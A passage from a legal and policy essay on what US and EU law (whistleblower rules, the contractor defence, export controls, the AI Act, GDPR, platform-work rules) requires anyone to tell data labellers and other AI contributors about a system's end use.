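Under section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, a defence contractor or subcontractor may not punish an employee for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing. These include gross waste of defence funds, breaches of law connected with a defence contract, and substantial dangers to public health or safety. The protection covers reports to an inspector general, a member of Congress or a responsible manager at the firm, among others, but not to journalists.

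The law protects people who report misconduct. It would not help a labeller whose only complaint was that a lawful drone programme was immoral.

Section 4701 also has a large exception. It does not apply to the intelligence agencies, according to *203.900 Scope of subpart* in DFARS, the Pentagon's supplement to the federal procurement rules. It also does not protect a contractor's employee who reports on an intelligence agency's activities or on something discovered while working for one. Several intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, are part of the Pentagon, so the exception covers much of the work that AI contributors might worry about.

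A separate section of the U.S. Code protects those employees by forbidding reprisals against staff of intelligence contractors and subcontractors who make lawful disclosures to designated officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2018) describes a 1998 law that gives intelligence employees and contractors a way to bring urgent concerns to Congress. The law that protects a person therefore depends partly on which agency the work is for. A contributor who does not know the client cannot tell which channel is lawful, and could lose their protection by choosing the wrong one.

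The Pentagon may not award a contract to a firm whose confidentiality agreements stop employees from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to the authorities. Crowdwork platforms also make workers sign such agreements, but it is doubtful that these workers count as employees under this rule, because platforms generally treat them as self-employed. Even if they did, a transcriber who does not know that the Pentagon is paying would have no reason to contact its inspector general.

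### Warning the government about dangers

David Boyle, a US Marine helicopter co-pilot, died on 27 April 1983 when his aircraft crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch could not be opened under water because it opened outwards. The case, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), established the government contractor defence.

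The U.S. Supreme Court held that a supplier of military equipment is not liable for a design defect under state law if it meets three conditions. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have matched them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The first two conditions are meant to establish that the design was the government's decision. The Court added the third because a supplier would otherwise have had a reason to keep quiet, since a warning might have lost it the contract and silence would not have made it liable.

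This partly reverses the incentive that suppliers face elsewhere. A data vendor exposes itself to liability by learning about a client's phone tapping, but a military supplier that learns of a danger can protect itself by passing the information on. The third condition encourages warnings like Dario Amodei's to the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous weapons.

The condition has gaps when the end use is hidden. It covers only dangers the supplier knows about, so a supplier does not lose the defence by failing to investigate. Whether a weakness is dangerous also often depends on the use. Suppose a fine-tuning firm notices that its model confuses ambulances with lorries at night. It may not mention this if it thinks the model will sort archive photographs, but it certainly should if it knows the model will help to choose targets. The warning also goes only to the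 government, so a supplier can meet all three conditions without telling its subcontractors anything.

It is unclear how well the government contractor defence fits AI. A government engineer can approve a drawing of a hatch, but a model's behaviour comes largely from its training data. A contract that requires 95 per cent accuracy doesn't specify which 5 per cent of cases the model will get wrong, so the supplier, not the government, may have made the choices that mattered.

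In 2016 an employee of the military contractor Fluor carried out a suicide bombing at a US base in Afghanistan. Fluor had hired him under a military programme that required contractors to employ Afghans. The attack killed five people and wounded 17, and the Army found Fluor primarily responsible, according to the Supreme Court's summary of *Hencely v. Fluor Corp.* (2026). Winston Hencely, one of the wounded, sued the company for negligence, but a lower court dismissed the claim because the military had been in command of the base.

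The Supreme Court revived the suit against Fluor on 22 April 2026 by six votes to three. *Boyle* protects a contractor for doing what the government directed, but Fluor had allegedly broken the government's instructions by supervising the bomber badly. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat Zone* (2026) adds that Congress could pass a law to restore wider protection for contractors. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that such trials could expose sensitive documents and interfere with the conduct of war.

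After *Hencely*, an AI contractor that wants to use the defence needs to show that officials actually chose the feature that caused the harm. It therefore has a reason to get detailed written instructions, which would probably reveal more about the end use. A subcontractor several tiers down would have to rely on instructions that somebody else received.

### Records of where the training data came from

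The Pentagon also has reasons to find out who contributed to an AI system. Since late 2022, Congress has passed most of its AI legislation as part of the annual defence act (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law in December 2025. Three of them concern the origins of a system.

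Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. According to Legis1, a site that covers legislation, the policy must address counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which somebody plants misleading examples in the training data. Anonymous labellers would be well placed to do that, so officials have good reason to ask a contractor who labelled its data. But that doesn't legally require the contractor to keep a record.

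Section 1532 bars the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and names the Chinese company DeepSeek. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* notes that the ban extends to contractors. A careful contractor would want to know whether any of its suppliers had used a banned model, for example to draft labels that people then corrected.

Section 6602 comes closest to requiring a record of the data. It requires the intelligence agencies to document "data provenance" when they track AI systems, according to ARI's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*. (ARI is an advocacy group that helped to shape parts of the act.) The agencies would have to get this information from their contractors. But provenance could mean just the name of the firm that sold a dataset, or it could include the platform and the country where people labelled it.

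All three provisions would send information towards the Pentagon. An official with a complete record could find out that people in Nairobi had labelled the images in a targeting system, while those people would still not know the system existed. But the record would at least make it possible to tell them, which no journalist has been able to do for Ismail.

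## What does export control show?

A data vendor that never asks about its client is often safer in court than one that does. Export control largely reverses that incentive. A supplier's permission to send something abroad can depend on how the buyer will use it, so governments had to decide what suppliers must find out and how to treat those who avoid finding out.

Frans van Anraat sold Iraq a chemical that can be used to make ink or mustard gas, and nobody could tell from a drum of it which one the buyer planned to make. Products with both civilian and military uses are called dual-use. The United States controls most of them through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces. The State Department has separate rules for weapons.

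### What counts as knowing

Many of the regulations apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of certain facts, such as the customer's plans. In BIS's *Definitions of Terms*, as it stood in August 2026, knowledge includes certainty, near certainty and "an awareness of a high probability". Officials can infer that awareness if a person consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. NYU's Compliance & Enforcement blog dates this wording to 1996 and notes that US anti-bribery law has used the same idea since 1988, mainly against companies that pay bribes through agents.

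Knowledge under the export regulations is easier to prove than wilful blindness, which under the Supreme Court's definition in *Global-Tech* also requires deliberate steps to avoid the truth. An exporter who thinks it highly probable that a customer works for Chinese military intelligence has knowledge even without taking such steps. A vendor that puts the chance at one in three probably does not, although the definition gives no figure for "high".

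In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard and replacing "high probability". Neither change appears in the current text. Under a reasonable-person test, exporters could have been liable for what they should have realised, as in negligence law. Without it, an exporter who honestly notices nothing generally doesn't break the rules that depend on knowledge.

### When a supplier has to ask

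Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, an exporter may take the buyer's word about the end use unless a specific rule requires more or something about the transaction looks wrong. BIS calls such warning signs red flags and gives the example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

When a red flag comes up, the firm must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination, then reconsider everything it knows about the sale. If the answers explain the red flag, the sale can go ahead. If they don't, the firm should either drop the sale or give BIS the facts, usually in a licence application, and wait for a decision. BIS may treat a firm that sells anyway as having known about the problem.

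BIS also warns exporters not to "self-blind", for example by having salespeople tell customers not to discuss the end use. A policy of avoiding bad information does not protect a company and usually counts against it in enforcement. An exporter that let customers stay anonymous, as Figure Eight did, would struggle to reconcile this with the advice, even if its reasons were innocent.

Keeping knowledge in one department doesn't protect an exporter either, because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the whole firm. BIS may also treat failing to report red flags to senior officials as another form of self-blinding. Exporters therefore have good reason to gather what their employees know in one place. If an exporter followed the guidance, a project manager who thought some recordings sounded like tapped calls would have someone to tell.

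BIS has published 29 red flags, two of which currently have little or no effect. One, about customers whose owners are on US trade blacklists, is part of a rule suspended through 10 January 2027, according to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026). The other concerns help with training AI models in an export category that BIS abolished in November 2026. The flags are only examples, so a firm can't ignore a strange order just because none of them describes it.

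### Licences that depend on the end use

BIS keeps a list of controlled products, but Part 744 of the regulations also lets it require a licence for an otherwise unrestricted item if the item is for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, certain missiles, or some military-intelligence bodies.

Section 744.6 matters most to people who work on AI, because it covers services as well as shipments. The section (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*) bars US persons from performing "any contract, service, or employment" without a licence if they know it may assist one of these uses. US persons are American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law, and anybody in the United States. The military-intelligence ban covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the countries under the strictest US embargoes. BIS presumes it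 will refuse a licence. The ban applies to the intelligence and reconnaissance units of armed forces, so it usually excludes ordinary police forces.

BIS can also tell a firm that it needs a licence. It may notify one company or publish a notice to everyone, and it must confirm an oral notice in writing within two working days. In August 2022, the US government informed Nvidia that it would need licences to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. Such a notice can draw on intelligence that no supplier could get by questioning a customer. But a firm that has received no notice must still follow the rules that depend on what it knows.

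An end-use statement is a buyer's signed declaration of what an item is for and who will use it. BIS expects US persons who deal with Chinese chip plants to review these statements along with public information and market data, and to assess what the product can do, so it evidently does not think a signed statement is enough by itself.

### The European Union's version

EU Regulation 2021/821 also covers products not on its control list. Under Article 4, an exporter needs authorisation to export such a product if the national authority tells it that the product may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military goods. An exporter that knows of such a purpose must notify the authority, which decides whether to require authorisation.

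Article 5 applies the same procedure to unlisted cyber-surveillance products intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The exporter's awareness depends on its "due diligence findings", which presupposes that it has investigated. In its 2024 guidelines, the European Commission interprets "aware" as positive knowledge, which is narrower than the American definition, but adds that exporters may not be passive. Member states can also require authorisation when an exporter only has grounds for suspicion.

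The abuses in Article 5 are much closer to the detention of protesters in Moscow than anything in the US military-intelligence ban is, but the article covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through information and telecommunications systems. Software for transcribing tapped phone calls might well qualify, but the transcripts used to train it probably would not, especially if the vendor had made them for sale to anyone.

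### Training models and renting chips

In May 2025 BIS warned that, under its end-use rules, a supplier may need a licence if it knows that an AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence (BIS 2025). The warning concerns models trained for companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. It covers selling advanced chips to a cloud provider that will train such a model, transferring chips already abroad for that purpose, and any service by a US person that may assist the training. BIS added that it could blacklist foreign firms that support such training even if they had broken no rule.

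The statement is guidance, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) argues that it gives exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a licence requirement. Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, is more cautious. It thinks BIS may be able to attribute knowledge to cloud providers in some cases, because the statement puts them on notice that Chinese customers may be training models for these purposes.

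If the lawyers are right, a government can weaken ignorance as an excuse by publishing a warning. In *Taamneh*, by contrast, the platforms' general awareness that terrorists used their services was not enough to make them liable. The drawback of a warning about Chinese customers in general is that it does not help a cloud provider tell a hospital's model from an army's, and a nervous provider might turn both away.

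BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its regulations did not cover cloud providers' supply of computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia, as long as it was not for a prohibited use.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed this exemption, effective 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will supply significant computing power to companies that are headquartered, or whose parent is headquartered, in China or the other embargoed places. Chip sellers and data centres must check who owns their customers.

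Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so about 760 would reach the threshold. Data centres that work as a single network count together. A centre that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence, and one that was already serving them has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

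This rule mostly depends on where a customer has its headquarters and how many chips it rents, not on the end use. A data centre can find out both without opening any files, but it usually can't see what the customer's model is for. They are crude substitutes for the end use, since a Chinese weather service needs the same licence as a Chinese weapons laboratory, although BIS can treat them differently when it reviews the applications. BIS made one exception that depends on use, for the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies, and a provider that relies on it will have to know what its customer is running.

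The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US. It formally repeals the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody enforced, and removes that rule's export category for model weights. The new rule is in force, but BIS could still change it after public comments close on 19 January 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, some of what BIS now says about the legality of earlier remote access is contestable.

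### Are labels and fine-tuning covered?

US export regulations define an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, so the work of drawing boxes around vehicles is not an item. A finished dataset might be one, because "technology" includes information necessary to develop a product, but it is unclear when training labels meet that description. Fine-tuned model weights no longer have their own category on the control list. They may still count as software or technology, in which case the end-use rules would apply.

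Section 744.6 is worded broadly enough to cover services such as labelling and fine-tuning, and the 2025 guidance expressly includes services that assist the training of AI models. But both apply only to US persons with knowledge that their work supports one of a short list of end uses. Sama, a San Francisco company, would be a US person, while a Kenyan who labels videos in Nairobi for an unnamed Chinese firm generally would not be.

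The US rules exist to protect national security and foreign policy, so they often don't cover the uses that trouble contributors. They don't obviously apply to any of the seven documented cases of data work in which the client or purpose was unclear. The known military clients, in Project Maven and at Appen, were American. NTechLab and Tevian were Russian, but they posted their tasks through Toloka's Russian subsidiary and supplied a city's camera system, not a military intelligence unit.

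### Buyers who lie

Asking about the end use achieves little if buyers can lie without being caught. The US State Department runs a programme called Blue Lantern to check what foreign buyers of American weapons have declared. Embassy staff contact or visit the buyer, either before the department approves a licence or after delivery, to confirm that the buyer is genuine, placed the order and is using the goods as promised.

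In several of its annual reports to Congress, the department rated roughly a fifth of completed checks unfavourable. An unfavourable result can mean that weapons went to somebody else, or that a buyer kept poor records or did not cooperate. The department also chooses cases that already look risky, so false declarations must be much rarer than one in five among all licences. Still, the checks have found problems that the paperwork did not reveal.

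People who smuggle AI chips have a strong incentive to falsify their paperwork. According to the US Justice Department, a Texas company called Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 over a scheme to export at least $160 million in Nvidia chips, some of which went to China. The paperwork misdescribed the goods and their recipients. In a related case, prosecutors alleged that buyers had falsely said the chips were for customers in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand, and that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand.

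Inspections can fail too. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia. The prosecutors alleged that the group set up dummy servers for inspectors to find after the real ones had gone.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not acknowledged this before. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026) and maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026).

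Senators from both parties were unconvinced. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records the chairman, Tim Scott, describing reports that Chinese developers remotely use American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying to justify sales to China. The committee also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company.

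In principle, a seller can comply with export controls even if its chips are smuggled, because compliance depends on what it knew about each transaction. It can believe that some of its chips reach China without knowing which buyer is responsible, but that belief makes it harder to dismiss a red flag in the next order. The senators were trying to find out whether Nvidia had missed such flags.

Data would be harder to police than chips. A server has a serial number and takes up space, so an inspector can look for it. A buyer can copy a file of labels in seconds and pass it on while keeping the original. But an end-use statement can still be useful even if it is false, because it gives prosecutors a specific lie to pursue and lets an honest supplier show that it asked about the end use.

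### An order for pictures of vehicles

Suppose a US labelling firm with workers in Nairobi receives an order from a company that registered in Dubai two months ago. The buyer wants boxes drawn around vehicles in 200,000 aerial images. Several things about the order should worry the firm, and most of them closely match BIS's published red flags.

| What the firm notices | The red flag | What it should ask |
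|---|---|---|
| The buyer has no website, staff or past projects | Little or no business background | Who owns and runs the company? |
| It describes the work as "traffic research" and won't elaborate | Reluctance to discuss the end use | What will the trained model do, and who will act on its results? |
| The instructions separate fuel tankers from lorries under camouflage nets | A product that doesn't fit the buyer's business | Why does a traffic study need these categories? |
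| It offers the full price in advance | Cash for an expensive order that would normally involve credit | Who is providing the money? |
| It has no view on how accurate the labels should be | Unfamiliarity with the product's performance | Who will check the labels, and how? |
| It will pass the labels to an unnamed "partner" | An uncertain final user | Who is the partner, where are its headquarters, and will it sign an end-use statement? |

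BIS's red flags about packaging, shipping routes and freight forwarders don't help here. The images are a better source of clues, since they may show where the vehicles are and what surrounds them. The firm should ask how the buyer obtained the images. The labellers in Nairobi may be the first to notice an airfield or a row of tanks, so the firm would do well to tell them what to look for and whom to contact.

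If the partner is Dubai's roads authority, and the authority confirms the project and explains the odd categories, the firm can do the work. If it is a reconnaissance unit of the Chinese army, the firm needs a licence that BIS will almost certainly refuse. The military-intelligence ban would not stop a sale to the French air force, though the State Department's weapons rules might. The ban also would not normally stop a sale to a police force that wants to track cars driving to a protest.

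If the buyer won't answer, the firm should decline the order or submit the facts to BIS and wait. If it goes ahead with the sale anyway and the user turns out to be the Chinese army, BIS could treat the firm as having known. The firm would not have broken the end-use rules if the user was in fact the roads authority, even if it had been careless.

If an established mapping company had placed the order, given a believable reason and raised no red flags, the firm could have accepted that reason without checking it, even if it was false. Whoever the buyer is, these rules do not require the firm to tell the people in Nairobi what it has learned about the client.

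## What must be disclosed about an AI system's purpose today?

Most disclosure law leaves contributors no better informed than export control does. It requires the firms that build an AI system to explain it to buyers, users and regulators, but it rarely requires anyone to tell the people who supplied the parts what the system is for. The table lists the main rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Who must tell | Who finds out | Is the purpose included? | Main exemptions |
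|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4), from December 2027 | Suppliers of parts | The provider of a high-risk system | No | Most free and open-source parts; military systems |
| EU AI Act, Article 53, since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models | Regulators, firms that build on the model and, in part, the public | Only the tasks the model is meant for | Many open-source models, from the documentation duties |
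| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 28(3) | The client, in a contract | The firm that handles personal data for it | Yes | Data that are not personal; national security |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 14 | Whoever decides how to use personal data | The people the data describe | Yes | National security; some cases where telling people is impractical |
| EU Platform Work Directive, due December 2026 | Platforms | Workers and their representatives | No | Work done outside the EU |
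| ILO Convention 193, not yet in force | Platforms | Workers and their representatives | No | Limited categories that a country excludes |
| EU due diligence directive, from July 2029 | Very large companies | The public | No | Smaller companies; how customers use a product |
| California's AB 2013, since January 2026 | Developers of generative AI | The public | Yes, in general terms | Defence systems available only to federal agencies |

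### Suppliers and the makers of high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act regulates a system largely according to its purpose. It attaches few duties to software that sorts holiday photographs, but classes software that ranks job applicants or helps police identify suspects as "high-risk". The provider of a high-risk system (the firm that puts it on the market, often the integrator) must manage the system's risks, document its data and test its accuracy.

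An integrator can't do this alone. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* points out that a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, and that some risks appear only when parts from different firms interact. This is a good reason for the law to make suppliers pass information downstream.

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to sign a written agreement with each supplier, setting out the information, technical access and other help that the supplier will give. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the European Commission's online version of the amended text, covers AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes, which is probably broad enough to include the work of a fine-tuning firm or a data vendor. But the agreement exists so that the provider can comply with the Act, and the provider does not have to disclose in it what the finished system does.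 A fine-tuning firm might have to explain how it tested a model without being told that the model will assess asylum claims.

A supplier can infer something about the end use when a customer asks for an Article 25(4) agreement. The customer is presumably building a high-risk system, which narrows the possible uses to fields such as biometrics, education, employment, policing, migration and the courts, or to product safety.

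Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, examines how these agreements could work in longer chains. If an employer's AI agent looks up job applicants through an outside web service, the connection may exist only while the agent is running, and the service's provider may never know that its service has become part of a high-risk system. The integrator may not know all its indirect suppliers either. Because a firm can't sign a contract with a company it can't identify, Schnurr recommends that each firm deal with its immediate neighbours and pass requests up the chain.

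This would be practical, but the integrator sends only a request for technical information up the chain, without explaining the end use. Schnurr does recognise that the integrator's knowledge of the use can matter in deciding which information is relevant, much as Oak Ridge's engineers needed to know about slow neutrons. The paper also suggests that suppliers should be able to ask an integrator to justify a request. If the integrator had to say which legal duty the request served, the answer might reveal something about the system.

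Schnurr would limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract concerning the high-risk system, and let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms. A supplier that knew of such a use and accepted it could not rely on that declaration. The argument is that otherwise the duties would spread to ordinary digital services, and suppliers might stop selling to makers of medical AI. That risk is real, but the proposal would also give a supplier a reason not to find out, because the declaration protects it best if it knows nothing. (The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from Apple and Microsoft, among others, though they bear no responsibility for its contents.)

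If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, Article 25(2) of the EU AI Act requires the original maker to share technical documentation and known weaknesses with that customer. This duty doesn't apply if the maker clearly specified that the system must not be made high-risk. A software firm in Europe can therefore avoid the duty with one sentence in its terms, and it need not be told when a customer ignores that sentence. By contrast, an exporter can get into trouble for telling customers not to discuss the end use.

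None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission may also limit some duties, including those in Article 25, where other product safety law gives equivalent protection.

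During the Omnibus negotiations, MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed to extend the cooperation duties to developers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final text of Article 25(4) mentions AI models, but it still requires information to be shared in only one direction.

### General-purpose models and armies

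Article 53, which covers general-purpose models, is part of a chapter that has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Developers must give firms that build on a model enough documentation to understand what it can and can't do, keep more detailed records for regulators, and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation covers the tasks the model is meant to perform and the kinds of system it can be built into. For a chatbot model, the tasks might be writing, coding and answering questions.

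The public summary is the only part a data worker could read, and it describes what went into the model. Someone who rated replies for a chatbot would not learn from it that a border agency now uses the model. The developer has no right to that information either, so Article 53 would not have helped Anthropic find out what the Pentagon was doing with Claude.

The Act's other duties would not apply either, because Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that a company sells or an organisation uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion covers private contractors as well as armies. The Omnibus amended other paragraphs of Article 2 but not this one. If an army shares a system with the police, the police work is not excluded, and police uses are often high-risk. The Act may therefore apply to a city's face recognition system but not to the same software on a military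 base, and a labeller who saw only the faces could not tell which of the two the work was for.

The EU AI Act requires providers to register many high-risk systems and their purposes in an EU database. Systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public, so contributors cannot look up the uses most likely to worry them.

### A contract that has to state the purpose

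The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the clearest exception to the pattern. It distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 28(3), the contract between them must set out "the nature and purpose of the processing", along with its duration and the types of data and people involved. A hospital that hires a vendor to label identifiable patients' scans must therefore tell the vendor what the labelling is for. Either party can be fined up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these rules.

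The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, wants the description to be detailed enough for an outsider to understand the risks. Its guidelines give "detecting unlawful entry" as an example of a purpose. A vendor given this description would know roughly what the power plant's cameras were for, and could ask for more detail if it objected.

If the vendor subcontracts the work, Article 28(4) of the GDPR requires it to impose the same data protection obligations on the subcontractor. A separate EU directive requires police forces to state the purpose when they hire a processor. European companies have signed contracts like these since 2018, which is good evidence that clients can put a purpose in writing and still outsource the work.

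The GDPR's disclosure rules don't cover much of AI work. Satellite images of tyre tracks, like the ones GeoHIVE posted, usually aren't personal data. A vendor that builds a speech dataset to sell to anyone, as Appen did, decides the purpose itself and has no client to ask. The GDPR doesn't apply to national security, and it may not apply when the client and vendor are both outside Europe.

The stated purpose can also leave out the end use. A police force that hires the vendor directly has to state its own purpose. But if an integrator buys the labels to build a product it will later sell to police forces, the contract might accurately give the purpose as only "training image recognition software".

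Under Article 28(3), it is mainly the vendor who learns the purpose. Its staff must promise to keep the data confidential, but the article doesn't require anyone to show them the contract. A self-employed crowdworker who labels personal data outside the firm's direct authority might count as a processor in their own right, entitled to a contract that states the purpose. A platform could reply that its workers follow its instructions closely enough to count as its own staff in this context, but that would be hard to reconcile with its claim that they are independent.

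Workers have a stronger right to know when the data are about them. Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR require a controller to tell people who it is, why it is using their data and who will receive the data, at least by category. On a project that the GDPR covers, a worker who uploads a selfie should therefore be told the purpose, but these articles don't require the controller to tell the worker who draws a box around the face. The workers who photographed themselves on Toloka probably could not have used this right, since the clients were Russian firms under contract with a Russian subsidiary. The right would be more useful against a European company behind a project such as "Spoofy Doo".

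The Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. They were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus took effect, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Rights for platform workers

A 2019 European directive on working conditions comes close to requiring employers to tell workers what they are making. Under it, an employer must tell temporary agency workers the name of the company they are sent to, as soon as it is known. Few data workers benefit, because the rule covers agency staff who work under the client's direction. It usually does not cover a labeller who works for an outsourcing firm under that firm's own managers, even if every label goes to one client.

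The Platform Work Directive is newer and concerns people who find work through apps. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) puts their number at about 43 million in the EU. They are better known for driving and delivering food, but the directive also covers online work such as translation, and so could cover data labelling. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that all but four missed the date. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia were among the four that met it.

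The directive gives workers a right to know about the software that manages them. The Commission's summary, in *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026), mentions information about automated systems, human review of significant decisions and a way to contest them. Platforms must also explain the aim of any automated monitoring. A labeller in Lisbon could therefore use these rights to find out why the platform times each click, but not why a client wants boxes drawn around people in a crowd.

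Article 20, a less prominent part of the directive, may be more useful for finding out the end use. It requires platforms to let workers contact each other privately and securely, and forbids platforms from monitoring those conversations. Workers could use these conversations to pool what they know about a project. Their confidentiality agreements might still restrict what they could say, and the directive covers only work done in the EU, so it would not help someone labelling data in Nairobi.

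An international treaty could reach further. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, adopted Convention 193 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Human Rights Watch's *ILO adopts landmark treaty on gig work* (2026) describes it as the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. According to Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026*, it covers data work and online freelancing as well as driving and delivery.

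The final draft of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) entitles workers to information about their pay and deductions (Article 11), automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work (Article 13), and the terms and conditions of the job (Article 18). Platforms must provide the information about automated systems before the work begins. No article mentions the client's name or the purpose of a task. A country could treat the purpose as one of the terms under Article 18, but platforms would probably object, and Article 24 requires governments to protect platforms' commercially sensitive information.

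Some other provisions would give limited help to a worker who had found out the purpose and objected to it. Article 5 lets workers leave a situation that they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to their own life or health. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) gives the example of an online worker exposed to harmful content. Article 5 does not protect a transcriber who fears that the recordings will endanger someone else.

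Article 17 forbids platforms from closing a worker's account on discriminatory "or otherwise unlawful" grounds. De Stefano, who assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, reads "unlawful" broadly, to include arbitrary and bad-faith decisions. If courts agreed, a platform would find it harder to remove a worker just for asking who the client was.

The Convention binds only countries that ratify it. It comes into force twelve months after the second ratification, which means June 2027 at the earliest. A country that ratifies it must apply it to people working in its territory, so ratification by Kenya would matter more to Nairobi's labellers than ratification by the countries where their clients are based.

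### Reports to the public

The EU's corporate sustainability due diligence directive requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and among their suppliers. In 2026 the EU narrowed it to companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. For companies based outside the EU, only turnover within the EU counts. The duties start in July 2029.

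A large AI company covered by the directive would have to consider whether its data vendors underpay workers or expose them to harm. It would ask the vendors about their workers, but nobody would have to tell those workers what the company was building. Downstream, the directive covers only distribution, transport and storage, so it does not require a company to investigate what customers do with its product.

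Companies must provide a complaints procedure that workers and trade unions can use, but a worker needs to know which company to complain to. The Kenyans who never learned which Chinese firm they were labelling videos for could not use such a procedure, even if that firm had to have one.

California's AB 2013 requires developers to tell the public more about purpose than the EU's rules on training data do. Since 1 January 2026, developers who offer generative AI to Californians have had to publish a description of their training data. It must include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, what kinds of labels they contain, and how the datasets "further the intended purpose" of the system.

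A data worker could read this like anybody else, but to learn anything about their own work they would have to know which dataset it went into. The description can also be very general, since a developer might truthfully write that human ratings help its assistant give better answers. The law covers generative AI, meaning systems that produce content such as text, images or sound, so it would not normally apply to the face recognition and vehicle detection software that labellers for NTechLab and Flock helped to build. It also exempts systems developed for national security or defence and available only to a federal agency.

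### Who may report wrongdoing

A contributor who discovers the end use may want to report it. A specific whistleblower law covers employees of defence contractors. For other AI work, protection depends on where the contributor is and whom they work for.

| Law | Who has protection | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job concerns serious safety risks | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law |
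| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, self-employed people, and staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers | Breaches of EU law in listed fields, and of the AI Act since August 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in the US Congress | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and serious dangers to public safety, health or national security |

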